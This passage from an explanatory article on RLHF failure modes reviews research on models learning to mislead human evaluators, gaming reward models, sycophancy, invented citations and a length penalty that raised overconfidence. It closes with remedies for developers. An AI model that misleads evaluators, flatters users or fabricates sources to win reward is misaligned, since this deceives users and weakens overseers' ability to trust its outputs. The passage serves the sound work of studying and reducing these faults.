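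A later check of the code casts doubt on the cause. A team including Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reports in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, that the reward models never received the passage and the policy received only its opening, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward model could not have identified a correct answer anyway, just as an annotator could not judge summaries of the beach post without seeing the post.

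The team repeated the training based on chat preferences with the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore mattered, but the older model probably contributed too. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other passage experiment or the programming experiment, where about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

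Wen's team replied in a LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They defended the setup as realistic because many developers shorten long texts and people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. The second point is somewhat persuasive, but human evaluators who skim a passage still get more information from it than a reward model that is given none of it.

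The human error rates still validly measure how convincing those particular models had become, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critics do accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In practice, developers need to ensure that the annotators, the reward model and the policy all have the material needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

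Other evidence suggests that responses can become more pleasing but less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements on the Marketplace benchmark.

### Whether SFT avoids these faults

SFT alone has no step that searches for responses a judge overrates. If 20% of the demonstrations contain lists, a model that imitates them perfectly will use lists 20% of the time, compared with over 99% in the example above. But SFT also copies the faults of whoever wrote the demonstrations. If a preference-trained model wrote them, the student learns its exaggerated habits. Choosing demonstrations by their reward also brings back the judge's errors, because Shapira's analysis of best-of-n sampling applies to any responses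 selected this way.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured how often models invented citations at each stage of training. Twelve open models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, and a language model with web search checked whether the works they cited existed. Compared with pretrained models, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times higher after SFT and 17 times higher after either DPO or the final stage. On a logarithmic scale, about 80% of the increase was present after SFT.

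Much of this happens because pretrained models rarely cite anything. SFT teaches a model what a well-sourced answer looks like without giving it the sources, much as Schulman's account of invented facts would predict. When prompts called for citations, the share of responses with invented ones rose from 39.5% to 68.9% in models that had been through SFT or later stages. Naboulsi does not conclude that rewards caused the problem, since following instructions alone could produce the same pattern. But a simple scoring model that rated the form of citations without checking them scored the fully trained model's response above the pretrained model's 86% of the time. An annotator who doesn't check sources may well favor the same responses.

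Sycophancy, by contrast, more than doubled during the DPO stage of Olmo 3. Dropping preference training might therefore reduce sycophancy but would leave most of the invented citations. A team should measure each fault after SFT and again after preference training before deciding which stage to change.

### Why penalizing a bias can backfire

One way to shorten a model's answers is to lower its reward for every token it writes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without such a penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170 and left scores on a multiple-choice test unchanged. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

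The likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models already tend to favor confident answers. The penalty reduced the reward for length, so training relied more on confidence. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore also favor flattery, although the penalty in this experiment had no clear effect on sycophancy.

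Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias has been removed or has only moved, so developers have to check what the policy writes after training with the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy together.

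Correcting the training data has had modest success. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected response was an artificially wordy, vague or flattering version of the preferred one. After further training on these pairs, reward models' rankings differed from people's on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. The method is cheap because a language model writes the pairs, but it works only for biases the team already knows about.

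### Matching the remedy to the symptom

To choose a remedy, a team needs to compare three measurements as training proceeds: the reward model's score, the preferences of ordinary annotators, and the judgments of careful reviewers who have enough time to check everything. The careful reviewers can detect a large problem from a few hundred responses.

| Symptom | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but annotators' preference does not | Fresh comparisons of current responses | A new batch of labels each round |
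| Annotators' preference rises but careful reviewers find more errors | Source texts, search tools and machine-written critiques | More time per label, and checking the critiques |
| Annotators are torn between long responses with different faults | Marking specific passages | About 9% more annotator time |
| Annotators reward style over requirements that can be listed | Rubrics | Writing the criteria, and slower judgments |
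| Reviewers find wrong answers that a program could catch | Verifiable rewards | Reference answers or thorough tests |

Fresh comparisons address the problem that Gao and colleagues measured, because they include responses that the reward model currently overrates. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with simulated feedback. Overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds, though the gains also shrank. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was the most reliable approach, since policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. Each round also needs enough comparisons. In Gao's experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, although today's pretrained models may need fewer. At $0.67 each, 2,000 comparisons cost about $1,340. If annotators themselves prefer flattery,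 however, the reward model will learn that preference again in each round.

A language model can help annotators catch errors they would otherwise miss by writing a critique of each response that points out possible mistakes. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies of such assistance had tested it on subtle, misleading errors. The closest evidence is the Skywork-Reward-V2 result described earlier, in which annotators' labels were more useful when they had help from search engines and language models. That result doesn't separate the effect of critiques from that of search. A team can test critiques directly by planting known errors in 100 responses, mixing in 100 sound ones, and showing critiques to only half the annotators. The sound responses matter because a critique can also describe a mistake that isn't there and lead annotators to reject a good answer.

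Marking passages records what is wrong with a response, not only which response is better. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, annotators highlighted passages they disliked in long answers and gave reasons, and an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote those passages one at a time. Each new version was then paired with the previous one and labeled as the preferred response. In human evaluations, the model trained on these pairs scored 1634 Elo points, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. That gap corresponds to winning about 73% of contests, with an interval from 51% to 81%. SFT on the fully corrected answers left the rating almost unchanged, at 1377 against 1383 for the original model. The test was small, with only 277 annotated responses, but it suggests that a model can learn more from seeing a fault next to its correction than from imitating the corrected text.

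Rubrics make annotators consider requirements they might otherwise overlook, but scoring responses worked less well than comparing them in the tests on legal answers and fiction described earlier. Rubrics work better for requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't. For qualities such as clarity, annotators can compare two responses on one criterion at a time. A policy can learn to exploit a rubric, so careful reviewers still need to check the results.

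Verifiable rewards avoid human judgment during training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong responses misled people far less often. But the check has to be thorough, because the programs that fooled the evaluators also came from training with an automatic reward, given for passing the two simplest tests. Before training, a team can have skilled reviewers examine a sample of responses that pass the check. If many are wrong, the team should add harder tests first.
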